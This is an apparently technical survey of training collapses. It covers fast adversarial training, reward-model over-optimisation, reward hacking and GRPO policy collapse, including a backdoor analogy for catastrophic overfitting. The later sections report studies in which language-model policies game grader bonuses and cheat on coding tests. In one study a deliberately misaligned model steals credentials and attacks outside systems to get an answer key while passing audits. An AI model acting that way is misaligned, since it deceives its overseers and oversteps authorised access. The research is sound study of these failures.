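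In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), Xie, Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed a related explanation, that the network fits the distribution of FGSM pictures and behaves arbitrarily outside it. Their remedy adds one picture per batch from a three-step PGD attack and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the FGSM and PGD versions. After 30 minutes of training on a single consumer graphics card, the network reached about 46% accuracy under a 50-step attack.

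SORA instead adjusts the length of the step. If the loss along the attack direction is a quadratic curve, two slopes are enough to locate its peak. Let v be the slope at the end of a step of length α divided by the slope at the start. The best step is then

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - v}$$

In the one-dimensional example v is −0.8/0.8 = −1, so the best step is 8/2 = 4, which lands exactly on the peak. In practice SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 (about 5/255), and caps the result at twice the radius. At radius 8/255, the cap applies when more than about 68% of the slope remains at the end of the step. SORA then draws a separate step length for each colour value, at random between 0 and α*.

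Finding the second gradient takes almost no extra compute. Updating the weights already requires a backward pass on the altered picture, and extending that pass by one layer gives the gradient at that picture. SORA smooths the ratio over earlier batches and applies the result to the next batch. The same two gradients also give an alignment measure, discussed in a later section, that may predict a collapse.

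The clearest results come from PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which several established methods fail:

| Method | AutoAttack accuracy, PathMNIST | AutoAttack accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 1.9% | 15.5% |
| SORA | 35.5% | 18.6% |

The researchers ran SORA with the same settings on every dataset, and ran each rival method with the best single configuration from earlier work. They also searched for better settings for the rivals, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets, such as CIFAR-10. Methods that look safe on the usual benchmarks may therefore be unsafe on other datasets.

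The evidence that variety in itself prevents collapse is mixed. On PathMNIST, the full method scored 45.6% under PGD-10. It scored 45.4% without the random draw for each colour value, but only 17.2% without the calculated step length. Matching the step to the curvature mattered far more there than varying it, which fits the linearity explanation at least as well as the variety explanation. On CIFAR-10, however, the calculated step stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so the calculation can hardly have prevented a collapse there, and the random draws are the more likely reason.

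All of these methods can be defeated by a sparse attack, which may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against $l_0$ Bounded Perturbations*, found that one-step training also collapses against sparse attacks, because the single step changes the wrong pixels, and that existing remedies do not properly solve the problem.

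### A trigger hidden in the attack

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch that someone planted in the training data, and then gives the answer associated with that trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) that a collapsed classifier works in much the same way, with the FGSM alteration as the trigger. In their account, one part of the network processes the picture and another processes the label information in the alteration. The theory therefore builds on the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

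The closest parallel is an "unlearnable" dataset, in which someone adds a faint, class-specific disturbance to every picture to stop others from training on it. Networks trained on these pictures learn the disturbance instead of the content. The main difference is that these networks do badly on unaltered pictures, whereas collapsed classifiers still do fairly well. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapsed classifiers' better accuracy to a weaker trigger, and they observed that unlearnable datasets with weak disturbances also leave accuracy on unaltered pictures intact.

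In their most direct test, which targets the trigger, they kept a running average of the FGSM alterations for each class and added a loss term that pushes new alterations away from that average. At radius 16/255, random-start training ended at 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step attack without this term and 21.0% with it. The term also prevented collapse with a second network, a second dataset and a second training method.

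Another finding in the paper is harder to reconcile with the theory. Before a collapse, the alterations for different classes form separate clusters, but afterwards the clusters overlap completely. If the alterations act as triggers that reveal the class, the clusters should stay separate. The paper's explanation is that the class information survives as a small component of alterations that otherwise look alike.

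The comparison with backdoors suggests two remedies. Defenders often remove a backdoor by training the network briefly on clean data. One epoch on unaltered pictures did bring collapsed classifiers out of that state, but the collapse tended to return when one-step training resumed. The other remedy acts on unusually large weights, which Zhao and colleagues saw in collapsed networks but not in healthy ones. They penalise each weight w by

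$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar{w}|}{\bar{w}} - 10\right)\,|w-\bar{w}|$$

where w̄ is the average absolute weight in the layer. The exponential factor is 1 for a weight ten averages away from w̄. It is about 0.007 at five averages and 7.4 at twelve, so ordinary weights are almost free to move. In three runs at 16/255 there was no collapse. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent it, and simply cutting off large weights only sometimes did.

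In the same comparison, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported success at that radius. The discrepancy may be because the two groups trained slightly different networks. The strength of the penalty may also matter, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that both GradAlign and N-FGSM needed stronger settings when networks were more likely to rely on easy features. Either way, a claim that a method prevents collapse applies to the method with its particular settings.

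### Drift that the training loss barely registers

The explanations so far concern the attack, the data or the shape of the loss around a picture. Pan asked where the weights go during a collapse. He paired each checkpoint with the running average of recent weights, which stays robust throughout, and moved from one to the other in a straight line:

$$w(s) = \bar{w} + s\,(w - \bar{w})$$

At s = 0 the network has the averaged weights w̄, and at s = 1 the current weights w. He did this for twelve pairs, 100 batches apart, six from before the collapse and six from after, and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77%, and the steepest part of the drop began about 60 to 80% of the way along. The loss was no lower at the collapsed end than at the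 robust end.

If the loss hardly changes along a direction, its gradient hardly moves the weights in that direction. Pan concludes that random variation between batches carries the weights away from the robust region and that training does nothing to bring them back. Averaging the weights over many steps cancels much of this random movement, so the remedy is to reset the weights to their average when robustness drops, as described in the section on monitoring.

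The flat path explains well why training does not recover, but it explains less well why the collapse starts. Pan's argument assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. He states that plain FGSM training breaks this assumption, because its weights drift steadily enough to pull the average along, and that resets cannot prevent the collapse there. Yet he measured the flat path on plain FGSM training. Something must be pushing the weights in that case, and the easy features described by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are a plausible cause.

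A change of 7.5% may also be larger than it sounds. Pan trained with label smoothing, which set the target probability at 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the other nine. The lowest possible loss is then 1.44, and giving all ten classes equal probability results in a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included the smoothing, a band of 7.5% on either side of 1.8, for example, covers nearly a third of that range. In runs by Xie and colleagues, the loss on FGSM-altered test pictures dropped visibly at the collapse. Whether the collapse is visible in a loss curve may therefore depend on how the developer defines the loss.

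Pan also seems to disagree with Zhao and colleagues about where in the network the damage lies. When Pan restored the parts of the network that had changed most to their earlier values, validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4% to 13%. It had been 41% before the collapse. This is evidence against a trigger pathway confined to a few layers, but the pathway could still be made of scattered large weights, which the outlier penalty targets.

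### Comparing the remedies

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255 from Pan and Yao's benchmark, with the standard deviation across three seeds. The last row is Pan's own method, which he ran with four seeds under the same rules.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 min |
| Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 min |
| ZeroGrad | 45.9 ± 2.2% | 32 min |
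| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 min |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 49 min |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 49 min |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 min |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5 ± 0.2% | about 63 min |

ELLE has the same aim as GradAlign and takes about half the time, but its results include the probable collapse that PGD-10 did not detect. LIET removes label information from the training attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for unaltered and altered pictures.

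N-FGSM is nearly as robust as GradAlign and takes a third of the time to train. LIET and NuAT come within half a percentage point of the best multi-step result in about 40% of the training time. The fair comparison for them is PGD with averaged weights, because the fast methods also use averaging. Averaging alone adds six points to PGD, so beating PGD without it is only weak evidence that a fast method is better.

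The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT's robustness fell to 14.4%, compared with 26.6% for LIET and 26.9% for averaged PGD. On the larger images of Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 10 hours, two hours longer than the multi-step training it is meant to replace, and was less robust (17.9% against 19.8%). N-FGSM reached 18.8% in just over two hours.

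These figures also don't show how often runs collapsed, because Pan and Yao scored each run by the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD-10. A run that collapsed halfway therefore usually receives the score of an earlier, healthy checkpoint. Plain FGSM has a spread of only 0.3 points, although it collapsed around epoch 20 in all three runs Pan later made with the same settings. He also identified 11 collapses in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 logs.

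Estimating the failure rate takes many more seeds than anyone has used. Pan's method had no collapses in four runs. If each run collapses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of four healthy runs is (1 − p)⁴. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^4 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.53$$

A method that collapses in half of its runs would still produce four runs in a row without a collapse about once in sixteen attempts. The benchmark uses three seeds, and if none of them collapses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%. A developer would need 29 runs without a collapse to bring that bound below 10%. With N-FGSM, those runs would take almost 16 hours, about as long as eight runs of multi-step training.

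Pan's own results show how much luck can contribute. Without resets, his method collapsed on two of the four seeds, and the average AutoAttack accuracy was 29.1%. With resets enabled, none of the four runs collapsed, but a reset occurred in only one. The other seed that had collapsed before did not collapse this time, even without a reset, apparently because the extra measurements had changed the sequence of random numbers.

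## Reward models: slow over-optimisation and sharp turns

Preference training uses a reward model as a cheap substitute for people scoring answers. The model's scores become misleading once training has moved the policy far enough from where it started, but in the best-measured experiments true quality then declined slowly. Most recorded sharp declines come from reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a particular flaw in the reward.

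### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe the three usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, developers train a language model on prompts paired with good answers. Next, that model writes two answers to each prompt, people pick the better one, and the developers train a reward model r on these choices. The training assumes that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

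$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where x is the prompt. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins 88% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the model from the first stage, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from it.

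People judge each pair once, and the reward model can then score any number of new answers, across any number of runs. A small reward model also needs less computation than a large automatic judge, because the computation per answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

### The over-optimisation law

Measuring how true quality changes during such a run would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating the score from a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they call the gold reward, as true quality. This gold model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then trained a policy against each smaller model and scored the policies with the gold model.

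Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

R is the average gold reward, on a scale where the initial policy π_init scores 0. The distance d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from π_init. The coefficient α sets how much reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the reward model and its training data. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

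With α = 1 and β = 0.4, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the law gives:

| Distance d | 1 | 2 | 4.48 | 6 | 9 | 12.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 36 | 81 | 148 |
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.09 | 0.00 |

The peak lies where the slope, α − β − β ln d, equals zero:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

In the example, α/β is 2.5, so d* = e^1.5 = 4.48 and the peak reward is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79.

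The shape of the decline does not depend on the coefficients. At k times the peak distance, the gold reward is k(1 − ln k) times its peak value. It falls to half its peak at k ≈ 2.16 and returns to the initial policy's level at k = e ≈ 2.72. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A policy that peaks at step 1,000 would then lose half its gain by about step 2,160. A collapse is far faster, taking a twentieth of the run or less.

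In best-of-n selection, the policy does not change. It generates n answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. The gold reward follows a different curve, d(α − βd), without the logarithm, and peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form from results with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that the gold reward does not change abruptly in that range.

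Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score is real, so true quality would keep rising.

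Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights.

In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not there was a penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while the KL divergence stays low. A KL limit set from past runs therefore offers little protection against a new kind of failure.

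### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in true reward over the initial policy is at most

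$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the initial policy cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The useful KL budget therefore grows very slowly with the data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to it.

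They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With p = 1, this 500-fold increase raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%. The measured peaks fitted the square root of ln M closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model (1 would be a perfect fit). A fit to ln M was almost as good, at 0.990, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly, at 0.571. These tests selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written. They provide some evidence about how large the budget should be, but did not measure how suddenly a policy in training fails when it exceeds that budget.

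A common precaution is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Suppose three models score a poor answer at 2.0, −0.5 and 0.3. The lowest score is −0.5, so the policy gains nothing from the first model's mistake. But if all three learned from comparisons in which long answers usually won, they may all overrate a long, poor answer, and even the lowest score will be too high. Aouad and colleagues cite several experiments in which ensembles helped, including those in a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others, whose title includes the conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Aouad and colleagues' own bound suggests one reason why ensembles don't eliminate it. The bound holds however a developer uses the comparisons, so an ensemble trained on the same comparisons cannot raise it.

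If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times, at equal distances during optimisation, the law of Gao and colleagues implies an extra gold reward of βd ln k. In the worked example, two rounds would raise the reward at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 3.04. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) saves more computation by leaving out both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on the human comparisons with the loss

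$$-\ln \text{sigmoid}\left(\lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from rejected towards preferred answers.

Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO and two related methods. Rafailov and colleagues used each method, at seven penalty strengths, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the permitted KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell, and the law Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. When the penalty was weak, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised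 almost immediately.

This was hard to detect from the training signals, because neither the loss nor the accuracy with which a policy ranked the preferred answer first was closely related to its win rate. Part of the reason is that different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one judgement that the first is better than the second and one that the second is better than the first. Any policy that has shifted equally towards or away from these two answers then has the lowest possible loss, even if it almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

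These declines look gradual, but the researchers tested only four intermediate checkpoints per run, too few to rule out a sudden fall.

### Thresholds in true reward

Over-optimising a reward model is one form of reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as training that raises the measured reward while degrading the intended objective. Reward hacking can happen with any imperfect reward, including an explicit formula written by a person.

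In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for sudden failures of this kind in four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained policies of different sizes on them. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as policies became larger, and for four of those it fell sharply at a particular size.

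In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journey times short, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the others. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The cars on the motorway, which were more numerous, then drove faster, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars stayed where they were and the average journey took longer. This can happen without open conflict between the flawed and true rewards, which were positively correlated in most of the settings, even in the policies that hacked.

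Whether a policy counts as a failure depends on what researchers choose as the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the larger policy kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions early. The researchers counted this as hacking because their true reward also included the political damage from imposing restrictions when there was no visible illness.

These thresholds are network sizes, so they compare separate runs and do not show a policy losing good behaviour during training. The one experiment on training length used the Atari game, where the true reward at first rose with the flawed reward and later declined. The thresholds matter most to a developer moving to a larger model, because a reward that worked on the smaller one may fail without warning.

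Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could identify the hacking policies. Each detector compared the probabilities that an unknown policy gave to actions with those of a trusted policy, and flagged large differences. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random hacking policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. A detector based on the average difference scored 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another, based on the range of the differences, scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. Even the high scores are uncertain, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

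### Hacking that takes over within a run

Researchers need to know the flaw in advance to see hacking begin during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in the reward. A language model graded each answer, and the policy received an extra 0.5 points if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They used the grade without the bonus as the reference test. They trained a policy with 4 billion weights in eight combinations of task and feature, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of them.

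Hacking began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. In five of the six runs, the share of answers containing the feature then rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The exception was the run with a bonus for a rigid output format. The model could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The starting time was related to whether the feature tended to occur in good answers. On an instruction-following task, the researchers calculated the odds of finding each feature in a successful answer, divided by the odds in an unsuccessful one, over the first 60 steps:

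| Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

A feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common as the policy improves, so the policy soon has many chances to earn the bonus. A feature that is rare or appears mostly in bad answers takes longer to spread, so 400 healthy steps don't rule out such a flaw in the reward.

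The feature spread suddenly, but quality fell less than it would in a collapse. On a set of medical questions, a policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4, while the one that learned self-praise scored 36.1, about a quarter lower. This was also below the untrained model's score of 42.8.

More training runs are available for programming tasks, but they bear on protective properties only by analogy. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters in 325 runs on programming exercises that the models could pass by cheating. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used a cheat. Models that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner, and the onset varied between repeated runs with identical settings. Hacking began earlier when more answers were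 sampled per question, and also when the exercises were ordered from easy to hard.

Their simulator, which predicts the onset from a few smaller runs, includes a term that multiplies the probability of each behaviour at every step. This multiplication alone can make steady growth look sudden. Suppose one answer in 10,000 involves cheating at the start, and each step multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.1. Cheating takes 74 steps to reach 10% of answers and only another 46 to reach 90%. When the rate is 0.1%, a developer who reads 200 answers has an 82% chance of seeing no cheating.

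In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), reward hacking emerged in all four model families tested. Explicitly telling the models not to hack delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

### Misbehaviour outside the training task

A policy that has learned to cheat may also start to behave badly elsewhere, so a flaw in one reward could lead to the loss of a safety-relevant property. Anthropic reported this effect in its own training environments in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and programming tasks with three known loopholes.

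Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. On the Frame Colleague test, two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed gave misaligned answers 65% and 39% of the time. On a general set of alignment questions, the figures were 5.5% and 7.5%. A control model trained without working loopholes also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not account for the whole effect. The researchers tested only one run throughout training. They tested each of the others at a checkpoint just after cheating had peaked, so those results cannot show whether the misbehaviour appeared suddenly or built up along with the cheating.

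The effect can be severe in a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model the size of its Opus series on 80 production environments with known loopholes. In simulated security tests, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. The published comparison covers only these two models, so it does not show how abruptly the behaviour changed.

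The trained model seemed aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or no reward for misbehaving. A reference test of that kind would have missed the change no matter when or how often the developer ran it. Something similar has happened outside deliberate experiments. After several of its models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which a misconfigured security exercise has no permitted solution.

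### What researchers call "reward collapse"

"Reward collapse" and similar terms refer to several different failures, and in some of them the reward stays high. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines reward collapse as a model's written reasoning shrinking below a set length while its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. The cause was a penalty on the length of wrong answers. Even a penalty 30 times weaker than the bonus for short correct answers triggered the failure by step 800, and removing the penalty prevented it. The experiments used mathematics problems, but they show that collapse can be caused by a penalty that a developer could easily dismiss as too small to matter.

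*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) uses the term "reward mode collapse" to describe small models that learn to earn the reward for correct formatting while their reward for correct answers does not rise. This need not involve a loss of ability, since the models may never have been able to answer correctly. A developer who tracked only the total reward would see progress.

Other terms refer to a loss of variety. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes "distribution collapse", in which a model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent. This can happen even when the reward is accurate, because a model trained only to maximise reward does best by putting all its probability on the single best-scoring text. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a model trained on its own majority vote, with a reward of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other, converges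 on whichever answer was most probable at the start, even if it is wrong.

The reward can also fall to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a question-answering run in which accuracy and the formatting reward both dropped to zero within the first 60 steps, while the loss and the gradient spiked. A second run with the same seeds did not collapse. Unlike over-optimisation, this failure is visible in the training signals. The spikes suggest that the policy update failed, which can happen even when the reward is accurate.

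## Policy collapse: how a small reward can take over an update

A policy can collapse even when its reward is accurate, because reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards before using them. In the best-studied case, a widely used algorithm turned a bonus worth at most 1% of the main reward into the strongest influence on the policy.

### From a reward to an update

A policy-gradient method changes the weights θ by

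$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's t-th token and η is the learning rate. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the token more probable. The advantage A_t determines whether the update raises or lowers that probability, and how strongly.

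*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, as the core algorithm for aligning models with human preferences. PPO makes several updates from each batch of answers and limits how far they move the policy. Let ρ_t be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

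With ε at 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, so the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With a negative advantage, the objective stops growing once the token is 0.8 times as probable as before. But if a token with a negative advantage has become three times as probable, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the update pushes the token's probability down with triple weight.

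Clipping does not guarantee stability either. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate once while training policies on a simulated running task (*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*). The policy trained with PPO, which uses clipping, collapsed and never recovered, while policies trained with two other algorithms stayed stable.

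PPO needs the critic to estimate advantages. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the critic, which saves memory and computation. It instead calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives that same advantage. The trainer adds a tiny constant ε₀, often one millionth, to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero.

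### Entropy collapse and reward hacking

The policy's entropy at a given token is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \ln \pi(v)$$

where v runs over all possible next tokens. A policy that chooses evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in this quantity during training.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the fall in entropy to repeated rewards for answers that are already probable under the policy. Most algorithms push all tokens of an answer in the same direction, so each such reward concentrates the policy further. This is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of answers. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that updates become brittle once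 entropy has collapsed, and that performance sometimes drops suddenly.

Entropy collapse, a loss of variety, and reward hacking can each happen without the other. A policy that is certain and correct has low entropy, and a policy can exploit a flawed reward in many different ways. In Wang's household-task experiments, one healthy agent's entropy fell to 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. In the agents that collapsed, entropy later rose again to between 0.39 and 0.52, but their success rate stayed at zero.

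### When every attempt in a group fails

Wang's agents had to predict certain features of their next observation at every step, such as their location. A program compared each prediction with what the agent then observed and gave it a score Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient λ:

$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

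Over a whole attempt, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total bonus is λ × (last score − first score) and can never exceed λ. Wang set λ to 0.1 and gave a reward of 10 for completing the task, so the bonus looked negligible.

Now suppose that all attempts in a group fail. Their rewards are Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ, where C is the task reward they share and sᵢ is the total change in attempt i's score. The advantage is then

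$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s + \epsilon_0} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where s̄ is the mean of the totals and σ_s their standard deviation. The coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Four failed attempts with totals of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give:

| Shaping total | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reward, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
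| Extra reward, λ = 0.01 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.1 | −1.16 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.01 | −1.16 | −0.39 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Without the division, λ = 0.1 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Without the division, λ = 0.01 | −0.003 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

With λ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.0258, so dividing by it multiplies every difference by about 39. Lowering λ to 0.01 makes both the differences and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the division multiplies by about 390 and the results are the same. A developer who reduces λ as a precaution therefore gains nothing in these groups.

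If the first attempt had instead completed the task and earned 10, the advantages at λ = 0.1 would be 1.50, −0.504, −0.500 and −0.496. The advantages of the three failures would differ by less than 0.01, and the update would mostly reinforce the success.

Groups without a success are common when the task is hard. If each of four attempts succeeds independently 20% of the time, 41% of groups contain no success. At a success rate of 5%, 81% contain none. A policy that learns to predict while neglecting the task fails more often, which creates a feedback loop by producing more groups in which only prediction affects the update.

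The worked example simplifies how Wang's trainer normalised rewards. The trainer pooled the rewards of individual steps across the four attempts, which gave up to 200 values per group. The coefficient still cancels, but advantages can be much larger. The maximum is 1.5 with four values and about 14 with 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt had failed.

The pool also contained a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, so the coefficient cancels fully only if the prediction reward varies much more than this penalty. The penalty alone probably did not cause the collapse, since the baseline runs had it too and did not collapse.

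### What the collapsed agents did

The study covers 74 training runs, three of which were unfinished at publication, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents did household tasks in a text simulation, shopped on a simulated website or explored a synthetic puzzle world. Wang preregistered predictions by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one before the relevant run had finished. Most configurations used only one seed and ran for 150 steps.

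All eleven household and shopping runs that kept both the prediction reward and the unmodified division collapsed. On the household tasks, the 8B agent reached 40.6% success at step 20, started to decline around step 48 and completed no validation tasks from step 65. The 4B agent peaked at 34.4% and reached zero at step 85, and the 1.7B agent reached zero at step 30. The 8B agent took about 17 steps to fall from its turning point to zero, and the 4B agent took about 40. Both declines lasted longer than a twentieth of the run, so they meet the rule of thumb for a collapse only if most of the fall came within a few steps.

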